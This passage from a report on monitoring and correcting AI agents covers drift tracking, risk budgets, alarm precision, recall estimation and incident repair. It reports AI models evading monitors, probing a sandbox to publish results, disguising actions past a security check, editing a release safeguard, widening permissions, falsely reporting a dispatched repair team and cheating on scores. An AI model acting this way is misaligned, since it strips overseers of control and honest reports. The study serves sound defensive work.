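Checking everything this closely would be expensive. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write that companies have to pay to store logs, run the monitoring models and have people review alarms. They recommend concentrating monitoring on the riskiest uses, and say that companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets instead. Many companies also lack the records that monitoring requires. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI report, finds that the software frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce them.

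### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Checking each action separately can miss harm that comes from several actions combined. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent finds the customer records, reads them, saves the data to a working file and sends an email through an external service. Each step seems reasonable, but the email contains the raw customer data.

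The SafetyDrift system tracks three things as the agent works: the most sensitive data it has accessed so far (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four levels), and how reversible its actions are (three levels). Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels of risk: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that has read a password is rated "elevated". If it then makes an irreversible network request, it moves to "violated", because the password may have left the company.

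Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the sequence of risk levels as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. They estimated these chances from 285 recorded runs:

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
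| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning that an agent which reaches it never leaves, since nobody can unsend an email. An agent at "mild" can get there within two steps in three ways: at once, after another step at "mild", or by way of "elevated". The total chance is

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

If the table is written as a matrix P, the last column of P^h gives the chance of reaching the table's last state within h steps from each starting state. Starting from "mild", the chance within five steps is 46%.

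The absorption probability is the chance of ever reaching "violated". Let Q be the part of the matrix that covers moves among the other four levels, and R the column of moves into "violated". The absorption probabilities are then

B = (I − Q)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. Every entry of B is 1, so an agent that ran for ever would be certain to commit a violation. This sounds alarming but follows from the design. The risk level can never fall, and at every level there is some chance of moving up. Real tasks end, after 8.3 steps on average in this study, whereas the rounded figures in the table imply an average of about 14 steps from "safe" to "violated".

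The data came from an agent built on Claude Sonnet, which worked through 40 tasks in a simulated environment, 357 runs in all. The risk depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from "mild", 97% from "elevated" |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56 to 67% |
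| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% |

SafetyDrift therefore uses a separate matrix for each type of task and raises an alarm when the predicted chance of a violation passes a threshold. In 72 test runs, it flagged 36 of the 38 runs that had a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and 4 of the 34 runs that had none. A language model that judged each step separately detected 53% of the violations and flagged 38% of the safe runs. Given the last three actions as context, the model detected 58% of the violations but flagged 47% of the safe runs.

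But the type of task alone predicts violations about as well. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it started would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full data (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The experiment therefore gives little evidence that monitoring the agent's steps improves detection.

SafetyDrift also defines violations crudely. It can detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation count in communication tasks.

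The database company would need its own rules, because under SafetyDrift's published ones only a network request can lead to "violated". A local command that destroyed every customer order would count only as "elevated" or "critical". SafetyDrift also gives every command the same risk if the agent runs them all through one tool, so reading a table and deleting it could be rated equally risky. It had only four violations to learn from in system administration, the task type closest to the agent's work.

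Records of the agent's actions should be kept for longer than one task. Suppose the agent pauses a backup on Monday because the backup is slowing the server down. On Thursday, in a new session, it deletes a table because it infers from the schedule that a backup exists. A monitor that resets with each task would miss the connection. The company could avoid this by attaching the record of the paused backup to the database rather than to the task.

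### A risk budget for the whole task

Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety, the system by Pan and colleagues that scores possible outcomes before each step, links the steps in a different way. They all draw on one risk budget. If the budget is 𝓑 and the steps so far have cost C, then 𝓑 − C remains. The system samples 200 possible outputs for the next step and calculates the spectral risk M, a weighted average of roughly the costliest 5%. It then decides:

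- If M is less than the remaining budget, the agent may take the step.
- If M equals the remaining budget, the agent may take the step but must then stop.
- If M is more than the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and the agent tries a different action. After about three failed attempts, the system gives a safe standard reply and ends the task.

The amount each action deducts from the budget depends partly on fixed rules and partly on a language model's assessment. Under the rules alone, reading a file deducts about 0.4, and a typical irreversible deletion deducts 6 × 2.2 = 13.2, where 6 is the base amount for a high-risk action and 2.2 is the multiplier for irreversibility. With the recommended budget of 20, the database agent could read three files and delete one table, leaving 5.6, which is too little for a second deletion.

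This limits how much damage the agent can do in one task, but the rules deduct the same amount for deleting the finance department's quarterly table as for deleting a worthless one. Only the language model's assessment could distinguish the two, and only if its context showed who needed the table. The budget also resets for each task, so an agent that made the same mistake in each of forty tasks would never run out.

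On average across four large models, the system reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's request from 77% to 45%. For instructions hidden in material the agent reads, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, at 62% without the system and 64% with it. The system required 2.34 times as much computing, mostly for the sampling.

When Pan and colleagues raised the budget, agents completed more tasks but more attacks succeeded. When they removed the budget from GPT-5.2's defences, the success rate of attacks placed in the user's request rose from 48% to 81%. These results support using a shared budget to defend against attackers. Nobody has yet shown that it prevents ordinary mistakes, which are the database company's main concern.

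### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's irreversible actions is harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful actions, and a false-alarm rate of 2%, meaning that it also flags 2% of harmless ones. On an average day with 500 irreversible actions:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
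| Flagged | 0.45 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 0.05 | 489.5 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, then

precision = (recall × h) / (recall × h + false-alarm rate × (1 − h))

Here, about 4% of alarms are real. The engineer gets about ten false alarms a day and a real one about every two days, and the monitor misses one harmful action every 20 days.

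Even with a precision of 4%, the monitor cuts the engineer's work from 500 requests a day to about ten, so she can spend more than 45 minutes on each instead of 58 seconds. If the monitor holds each flagged action until she has decided, and she always decides correctly, the harmful share falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the company's limit for permanent data loss.

The database engineer won't always decide correctly, especially as the agent improves. If 1 in 10,000 of the agent's actions were harmful, she would see a real alarm about once every 22 days, after more than 200 false ones. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of analysts in computer-security centres suffer from burnout, and that analysts routinely miss critical signals among the false alarms. If the engineer dismissed a third of the real alarms, her combined recall with the monitor would fall from 90% to 60%.

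Using two monitors in sequence can reduce false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic did this with its filters for harmful answers. A check that needs little computing runs on everything, and one that needs more runs only on what the first flags. This cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%. For the database agent, suppose the first monitor has 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and the second has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If their mistakes are independent, the pair has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, or 2.5 false alarms a day. Two similar models would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

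The database company can accept the delay of a slow check on its irreversible actions, because the check can stop a deletion in time. Dhodapkar and Pishori consider a language-model judge impractical at scale because it takes about 0.6 seconds per step, but 500 such checks a day take only five minutes in total.

### Estimating recall when harm is rare

The company can measure the false-alarm rate within days because the engineer reviews every alarm, but recall is much harder to measure because nobody reviews the actions that raised no alarm.

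The quickest method is for engineers to insert a known harmful action into each of a set of recorded trajectories and pass them to the monitor without running anything. If the monitor flags 90 out of 100, its recall on such cases is probably between 83% and 94%. OpenAI also uses synthetic cases to check its monitor. But engineers can only insert failures they have thought of. A monitor could flag every inserted deletion of a customer table and still miss the agent's 60-day rule, because deleting an old temporary table looks harmless.

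Random human review can uncover failures nobody thought of, but it is slow. About 1 in 9,800 actions that raise no alarm is harmful. An engineer who checked 20 of these actions a day would find a harmful one after about 490 days on average. Checking the 30,000 needed to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are harmful would take her more than 480 hours, even at 58 seconds each.

A reviewer will find harmful actions that the monitor missed sooner if she samples the more suspicious actions more heavily. Most monitors score each action and raise an alarm above some threshold. Suppose 80% of the missed harmful actions are among the 5% of actions that scored just below the threshold. If she draws her 20 daily cases from that group, she should find a missed harmful action in about a month. To estimate the monitor's recall, she then weights each case by the inverse of its probability of being sampled,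 as in importance sampling. She should still review some low-scoring actions, because those include the failures that the monitor is worst at detecting.

The company also discovers some harm later, when a report fails or a customer complains. It can look up each case and see whether the monitor flagged it. But it never discovers some of the harm, which makes recall look too high. In 90 days, the monitor would flag about 40.5 harmful actions and miss 4.5. If the company discovered only half of the missed ones, it would calculate a recall of about 95% instead of 90%.

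A second monitor of a different kind gives another estimate of the first monitor's recall. If the second monitor finds 30 confirmed harmful actions and the first flagged 27 of them, its recall is about 90%. This works only if the two monitors miss different types of harm. The estimate leaves out any type that both miss.

### When the agent drifts away from its monitor

Recall can also fall while the monitor stays the same. Suppose the agent writes a script for deleting tables, and the monitor often fails to recognise the script's commands as deletions, so recall drops from 90% to 60%. The monitor now misses a harmful action every 5 days instead of every 20, but the number of alarms falls only from 10.4 a day to 10.3, which nobody would notice. The engineers therefore need to run the seeded cases again after every weight update and every new tool, and to rewrite them to match how the agent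 currently works.

If the monitor raises false alarms over a better procedure that the agent has learned, raising the alarm threshold would reduce the workload but also lower recall. It is better to give the monitor examples of the new procedure and then measure both rates again. (Some guardrails make such changes themselves, which "Turning an observed failure into a lasting correction" covers.)

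The company can detect drift in the agent itself by tracking common behaviours instead of rare failures. Suppose the tested version skipped the backup check in 2% of its irreversible actions. With 3,500 such actions a week, chance alone would usually move the weekly rate by only about 0.24 percentage points, so a jump to 3% would be clear within a week.

To catch gradual drift, the company can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small excesses over a fixed target:

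S_new = max(0, S_old + x − target − allowance)

Here x is this week's figure, and the allowance absorbs ordinary variation. Suppose the target is 2%, the allowance is 0.25 points and the alarm goes off when S reaches 1 point. If the share of skipped checks rises from 2% by 0.1 points a week, S reaches 1.25 in week seven, when the share is only 2.7%. Comparing each week with the one before would have missed the rise, because each change is only 0.1 points.

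The company should track several such measures, including how many tables the agent deletes per task, how often it asks for help and which tools it uses. An alarm may mean that the tasks have changed rather than the agent. To find out, engineers can run the frozen, tested version on the same tasks in shadow mode. If that version also skips more checks, the tasks have changed.

### Keeping monitor scores out of training

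A monitor's alarms, like other early signs of harm, become less reliable if the developer trains the agent to avoid triggering them, because this training rewards harm the monitor misses as much as harmless work.

Suppose 10 of the agent's 10,000 actions are harmful and the monitor flags 9 of them. The developer then trains the agent with a penalty for every alarm. Afterward, 3 actions in 10,000 are harmful and the monitor flags 1. The agent is safer, but the monitor's recall has fallen from 90% to 33%, and it now misses 2 harmful actions instead of 1. A manager who saw only that correct alarms had fallen from 9 to 1 would greatly overestimate the agent's improvement.

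Removing flagged trajectories from the weekly training data has a similar, milder effect, because the harmful trajectories that remain are the ones the monitor missed. Choosing the version with the fewest alarms also favours versions whose harmful behaviour the monitor misses. At least one monitor should therefore influence neither training nor the choice of version.

An agent that keeps notes can learn to avoid alarms without training. If it finds out which commands the monitor blocked, it may write down a variant that got through. The scaffold should therefore tell the agent only that it has to stop or ask, and should keep the monitor's verdicts out of the notes. But the agent then learns nothing from a justified alarm until an engineer turns it into a lesson.

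### Monitoring written reasoning

Reading an agent's reasoning has so far been one of the best ways to detect misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, compares monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they flag by the share of good cases they leave alone. Random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that read only the agent's reasoning did significantly better than monitors that read only its actions and final answers. (This score ignores how rare harm is. The database company's monitor would score 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88, despite its precision of 4%.)

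GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to the system card, this is mainly because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Monitors that read the full trajectory also did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths, while monitors that read only actions did better.

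Astra also depends less on written reasoning than Sol does. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve, without written reasoning, half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For Sol, the figure was under 4 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra's result may be too high if it saw some of the problems in training.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests where it was instructed to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so harmful plans that need a lot of reasoning should still be visible.

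Less revealing reasoning makes OpenAI's other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The simplest explanation is that Astra behaves better, which other tests support. But because the monitor also reads the reasoning, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour the monitor missed.

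The cause of the change is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. Keeping monitor scores out of training may therefore be necessary but not enough.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the reasoning can take place before the model writes anything. OpenAI doubts that this design explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune spoke to were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the design further until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI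 researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including classifiers that monitor a model's internal activations. It already uses such classifiers to detect dangerous biological and cyber requests, and trains them separately for each model because activation patterns differ. If an agent's weights changed every week, engineers would at least have to check weekly that the classifier still worked.

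Most of the database agent's likely failures are honest mistakes, which it has no reason to hide. When it follows the shortcut from the test server, its reasoning may well mention the note it relies on. A monitor with a list of live servers could detect that the note doesn't apply, but one with only the agent's own information would probably accept the reasoning, as the agent did.

### Limits that don't depend on a model's judgement

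Some protections work even if the agent and every monitor are wrong. The company can enforce these in the database and its permissions:

| Fixed limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The agent's credentials don't permit the option that also empties related tables | The loss of the customer orders |
| The database allows deletions on only one server a day | One mistaken rule destroying tables on forty servers in a night |
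| "Deleting" a table moves it to cheap storage for 100 days | The loss of a table that someone needs once a quarter |
| The agent has no access to the backups | The loss of a table together with its copy |

The 100-day hold is probably the most valuable, because it makes an irreversible action reversible. The finance department would notice that its table was missing, and an engineer could restore it. The hold uses extra storage, and it wouldn't suit data that the law requires the company to erase promptly.

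The agent must not be able to change these limits. In OpenAI's simulation, a safeguard allowed releases only from a reviewed branch of the code, and Astra changed the script to make an exception. In another task, it gave a scheduled helper more permissions than the job needed and turned off approval for individual actions. If the database agent can edit the file that contains its deletion limit, the limit still depends on the agent's judgement.

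Srikumar and Nguyen argue that constraining agents can't replace monitoring them, because constraints alone assume that people can predict failures, and monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict. The limits above depend only partly on such predictions. The company can set a 100-day hold without foreseeing the 60-day rule or the finance department's report, as long as it knows that a deleted table might turn out to matter.

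A hold can't undo a data leak, and a limit on deletions doesn't stop the agent from corrupting a table row by row. Tight limits also prevent useful work. An agent that may delete tables on only one server a day can't free space on three servers whose disks fill up at once, so someone has to decide whether to lift the limit.

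## Turning an observed failure into a lasting correction

Restoring a table from the 100-day hold repairs the damage, but the agent still has the rule that led it to delete the table. Suppose the agent deletes a table that the finance department needs for its quarterly report. The department notices 30 days later, when it starts the report, and an engineer restores the table within minutes. If nothing else changes, the agent will delete the table again once it has gone unread for another 60 days.

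### From the first report to restored access

The company's response could have seven steps:

1. Contain the failure. Engineers send every deletion back to a person, on all forty servers. They stop the agent from saving notes and stop the weekly training. They also stop the hold from erasing tables that reach 100 days, because some of those may be mistakes too.
2. Preserve the record. Before rolling anything back, they save the trajectory, the notes the agent retrieved, the monitor's scores and the version that acted. That version is four weekly updates old, so this works only if the company kept it.
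3. Reconstruct the cause by replaying the decision in a sandbox and changing one thing at a time.
4. Search for relatives, meaning other failures with the same cause.
5. Choose where to make the repair.
6. Test the repair on new variants of the failure and on harmless cases that resemble it.
7. Restore access in stages, as with a new release.

Reconstructing the cause takes many replays, because the agent doesn't act the same way every time. The engineers might find this:

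| What they changed | Deletions in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 |
| Removed the 60-day note | 11 |
| Kept the note but showed the agent a year of access history | 4 |
| Removed the note and used this week's weights | 38 |

The second and third rows suggest that the agent relied on the note because it couldn't see who used the table. The last row shows that deleting the note is no longer enough, because four weeks of training have put some of the habit into the weights.

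To find similar cases, the engineers search the last 100 days, which contain 50,000 irreversible actions. They pick out the deletions for which the agent retrieved the note, then look for tables that had previously gone unread for more than 60 days before someone read them again. Suppose they find nine, including one that feeds the annual tax return. Nobody would have noticed that this table was missing until long after the hold had ended and the table had been erased.

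### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI took most of these steps with a model that it had designed to work alone for very long periods and was using internally on a limited scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one case, a model working on a public benchmark was told to share its results only inside the company, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them instead. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but the information could not be made private again because other participants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it.

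In the other case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked it, it disguised its actions to get past the check. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both described this openly. OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

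- It built new tests from the incidents. These resembled real use more closely than the old tests, including in how long the tasks lasted.
- It retrained the model. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember helped the model to keep behaving well for longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.
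- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and the monitor's interventions.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

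This is one of the fullest public accounts of such a repair, but OpenAI assessed its own work and gives no figures for the number of replays, the share of misbehaviour caught or the false alarms. OpenAI also notes that a replayed session may not go wrong in the same way, so a single clean replay is weak evidence that the repair worked.

The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it had no effect because it timed out. The database company should rate such a near miss by what the command would have done.

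### Choosing where to repair

The company can repair the finance table's case in five places:

| Place | Possible repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Remove the agent's right to delete the finance department's tables | Blocks useful deletions too |
| Guardrail | Escalate deletions of tables that someone reads at long intervals | The agent keeps proposing them |
| Memory | Replace the 60-day note with an instruction to check a year of access history | The agent may not retrieve or follow it |
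| Reward | Wait 100 days before rewarding a deletion | Slows down all learning about deletions |
| Weights | Add similar cases to the safety examples in each update | May change other behaviour, and engineers can't read the result |

Permissions and guardrails are quick to change, so they suit the first day, but they leave the cause in place. In this case, the replays showed that the note and the weights caused the failure, and the reward would teach the habit again because complaints come too late to affect it. The company therefore also needs to repair the note, the weights and the reward, and should retest the safe behaviour that "Updating the weights from use without losing safe behaviour" explains how to preserve.

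### Too narrow and too broad

An obvious first repair, a guardrail that blocks the deletion of this table by name, is too narrow, even though it passes a regression test built from the incident. It does not cover the tax table or the table that the finance department creates under a new name each January. It also does not stop the agent from emptying the table instead of deleting it.

After a second incident, the company might make too broad a correction, such as requiring approval to delete any table that anyone has read in the past year. If that covers 400 of the 500 irreversible actions a day, the engineer is back to having 72 seconds to review each request. She will start approving requests without looking, and disks will fill up while requests wait.

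A better rule would escalate a deletion if someone has previously read the table after a gap of more than 60 days, or if the table is too new for its history to show. To compare the three rules, the engineers could write 20 dangerous cases and 10 harmless ones that look similar:

| Correction | Dangerous deletions stopped | Harmless deletions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Block the table by name | 2 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
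| Escalate any table read in the past year | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Escalate tables with long gaps or short histories | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 |

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same double test to chat models. It contains 400 cases in which one of eight models gave a harmful answer. For each case, another model writes 19 harmful variants of the request, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also writes ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five with the same alarming words. One score measures how many of the harmful requests the repaired model refuses, and the other measures how many of the harmless ones it still answers.

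In tests of four repair methods that alter a model's internal activations while it runs, some repairs stopped the harmful variants of the original failure but also made the model refuse many similar but harmless requests. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only the original failure and overall performance would have approved these repairs.

Software repairs are often too narrow. A separate benchmark with the same name, *PatchBench* (2026), has AI agents fix security faults in programs. One leading agent produced 81 repairs that passed the original test but failed further checks. In 41 of them, the agent had blocked only the route described in the fault report, and other inputs still reached the same fault.

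### LiSA: learning rules from occasional reports

Engineers can't investigate every small mistake so thoroughly. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a guardrail that turns users' reports into rules automatically. The guardrail is a language model that allows or refuses each proposed action. Its weights never change, but it can consult a growing set of written policies:

1. Users report some of the guardrail's wrong decisions.
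2. At the end of the day, a stronger model turns that day's reports into at most three general policies. Each recommends either allowing or refusing. For example, one policy allows professionals in confidential roles to share information that is already public.
3. The system merges similar policies and adds up the reports that support and contradict each one.
4. It groups similar past cases and looks for groups with conflicting verdicts. For each such group it writes two narrow local rules, one for allowing and one for refusing, which list the details that differed. In one group, the difference was whether a person had attended a public lecture or a fringe event.
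5. When a new case arrives, the system retrieves up to two local rules and two general policies. It discards general policies with too little evidence behind them. The guardrail then decides which of the rest apply. If nothing is left, it decides as it would have without any policies.

The evidence requirement stops one mistaken report from becoming a rule for everyone. Suppose a policy has s supporting reports and c contradicting ones. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at first, the policy's accuracy now follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. LiSA takes the value that the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability and uses the policy only if that value is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the value is

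0.05^(1/(s + 1))

which is 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. A policy therefore needs five supporting reports, or about seven if one report contradicts it. Simply requiring a high share of supporting reports wouldn't work, because a policy with one report in its favour already scores 100%.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two sets of privacy decisions and one of harmful requests to agents. They simulated five to ten days of work with 50 or 60 cases a day, and measured performance on separate cases. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of correct alarms and is 1 for a perfect guardrail. In the last column, the researchers had reversed a random 20% of the reported verdicts:

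| Method | Correct reports | 20% wrong reports |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail (updates a checklist) | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| Synapse (retrieves similar past cases) | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank (general policies only) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

General policies help a lot when reports are correct, but they also spread the mistakes in wrong reports. With correct reports, the local rules mattered most, and removing them lowered LiSA's score to 0.931. When 20% of reports were wrong, the evidence requirement mattered more, and removing it lowered the score to 0.854, no better than ReasoningBank's.

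The requirement has a weakness that Kim and colleagues don't discuss. Each new policy starts with the support of every report from that day that has the same verdict, even if the reports are about different things. If six users report six unrelated actions that the guardrail should have refused, a policy based on one of them meets the requirement immediately.

The tests were also easier than real work. All the guardrail's mistakes were reported to it the same day, and the wrong verdicts were random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be late or systematically wrong. For the database agent, every deletion that seems harmless for a month supports the 60-day rule, while evidence against the rule appears once a quarter.

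A threshold of 0.55 is far too low for a policy that permits deletions. To be 95% confident that such a policy is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, the formula requires about 30,000 supporting reports without a contradiction, as does the rule of three. A policy that sends more deletions to the engineer could use a low threshold, since its mistakes waste only time. LiSA allows separate thresholds for the two kinds of policy, but Kim and colleagues haven't shown that this works in practice. Until someone does, the company could let such a guardrail learn to be stricter on its own but have a person approve every policy that makes it more permissive.

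### SafeCoEvo: updating instructions and guardrail together

LiSA changes only written policies. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also retrains the guardrail, but leaves the model that performs the tasks unchanged.

After every task, a separate model reads the trajectory and a verdict on whether the result was safe and complete. It can then edit five kinds of text: general instructions, remembered lessons, skills, permission rules, and guidance on interpreting the guardrail's warnings. It has to choose the narrowest place that can hold the lesson, but it can also leave everything unchanged. It can add a new skill only after the same problem has appeared in three separate tasks. It must never write a lesson on how to get around the guardrail.

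In one example, a user reported power cuts in the north of a city. The agent noted that it couldn't tell which part of the grid this meant, but ordered a repair team to Sector 1 anyway. It then told the user the team was on its way, although the system showed nobody had gone. The updating model saved two lessons: don't change critical infrastructure while the target is unclear, and report what the system shows.

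The guardrail learns more slowly. After 512 tasks, reinforcement learning updates its weights using its past decisions, and penalizes approving a dangerous action more than blocking a harmless one. A divergence penalty keeps the updated guardrail close to the original.

Cheng and colleagues ran 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, from one benchmark of general safety problems and one of deliberate attacks. They then froze the system and tested it on 100 new general cases and 200 new attack cases. The table gives the share of tasks with an unsafe outcome:

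| System | While learning | New general cases | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 74.7% | 45% | 89.5% |
| SHE (an earlier method that revises its instructions) | 24.1% | 29.6% | 29% |
| SafeCoEvo without learning | 28.4% | 17% | 20% |
| SafeCoEvo, learning through text only | 18.0% | 23% | 0% |
| SafeCoEvo, text and guardrail | 14.0% | 23% | 0% |

In the new attack cases, the system without learning completed 2% of the tasks and the full system completed 88%. But on new general cases, which are closer to the database agent's problems, results were slightly worse with learning. The difference was six more failures in 100, which could be chance, and a guardrail trained on all 1,024 tasks brought the failure rate back to 17%. Still, no version did better on these cases than the one without learning.

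SafeCoEvo also gets a reliable verdict after every task, which the database company can't supply. Before an update takes effect, the system checks only its format. It doesn't replay earlier cases, so a new lesson can undo an earlier one. The company would have to add its own regression tests.

### Letting AI agents develop the repair

Agents can also do the research that a repair requires. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that uses fine-tuning to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias, with little human involvement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and privacy violations.

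For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The score came from three to five public benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

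share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. They rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. A monitor checked each method's code before it ran and blocked any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

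Anthropic, which supported the study, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the researchers. These averages exaggerate the agents' advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. That method also did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

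In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The score is less independent here because it came from the same simulated conversations the agent was optimising for.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

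The study's method needs benchmarks, which is its main limitation for the database company. Chen and colleagues say that some failures are too new or too rare to have any, and propose research on tools that turn a few transcripts into a realistic test. They also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters here because the database agent gets more training every week. A version of the study on Anthropic's research blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the narrower "well-characterized" fits the evidence better than this bolder title.

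*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on less measurable problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, making everyone wrongly confident. An agent could draft a repair for the 60-day rule and test it overnight, but an engineer should decide whether the tests represent the real cause, because that is harder to measure.

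### Overfitting to known failures

All these methods may correct only the failures already seen. If a company builds tests from past failures and improves the agent until it passes them, the agent may learn only to pass those tests. Developers may also focus too narrowly, building every new monitor and rule around the last incident.

There is good evidence of overfitting. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. In SafeCoEvo, the guardrail did best on separate validation tasks after 13 rounds of training and then got worse, although its training error stayed low. Overfitting doesn't rule out real improvement, however. Chen and colleagues' methods did carry over when the agents had to improve on several different benchmarks at once. OpenAI says that better results on its incident tests led to safer behaviour in real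 use, though it doesn't say by how much.

The usual protection is to hold out some variants while developing the repair. Paraphrases of one disk alert are too alike for this, so the engineers should hold out whole kinds of cases. They could develop the repair on quarterly finance tables and hold out the annual tax table, a table that staff need only after a power failure, and a cleanup script that empties tables without deleting them. Someone who didn't work on the repair should write the held-out cases.

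If a repair fails on held-out cases and the engineers revise it until it passes, those cases have become part of development, and the engineers need new ones to test the repair. Even if the agent handles 30 new variants without a failure, this shows only that it mishandles fewer than about 10% of such cases.

A repair can pass held-out tests and still leave the cause in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three common ways to prevent or correct emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow bad training. These were mixing harmless data into the training, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples to account for the bad behaviour. All three could make a model look normal on standard tests, but it still misbehaved as broadly as an uncorrected model when the right trigger appeared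 in the context. The triggers can be hard to predict, so adding more ordinary test cases may not reveal them.

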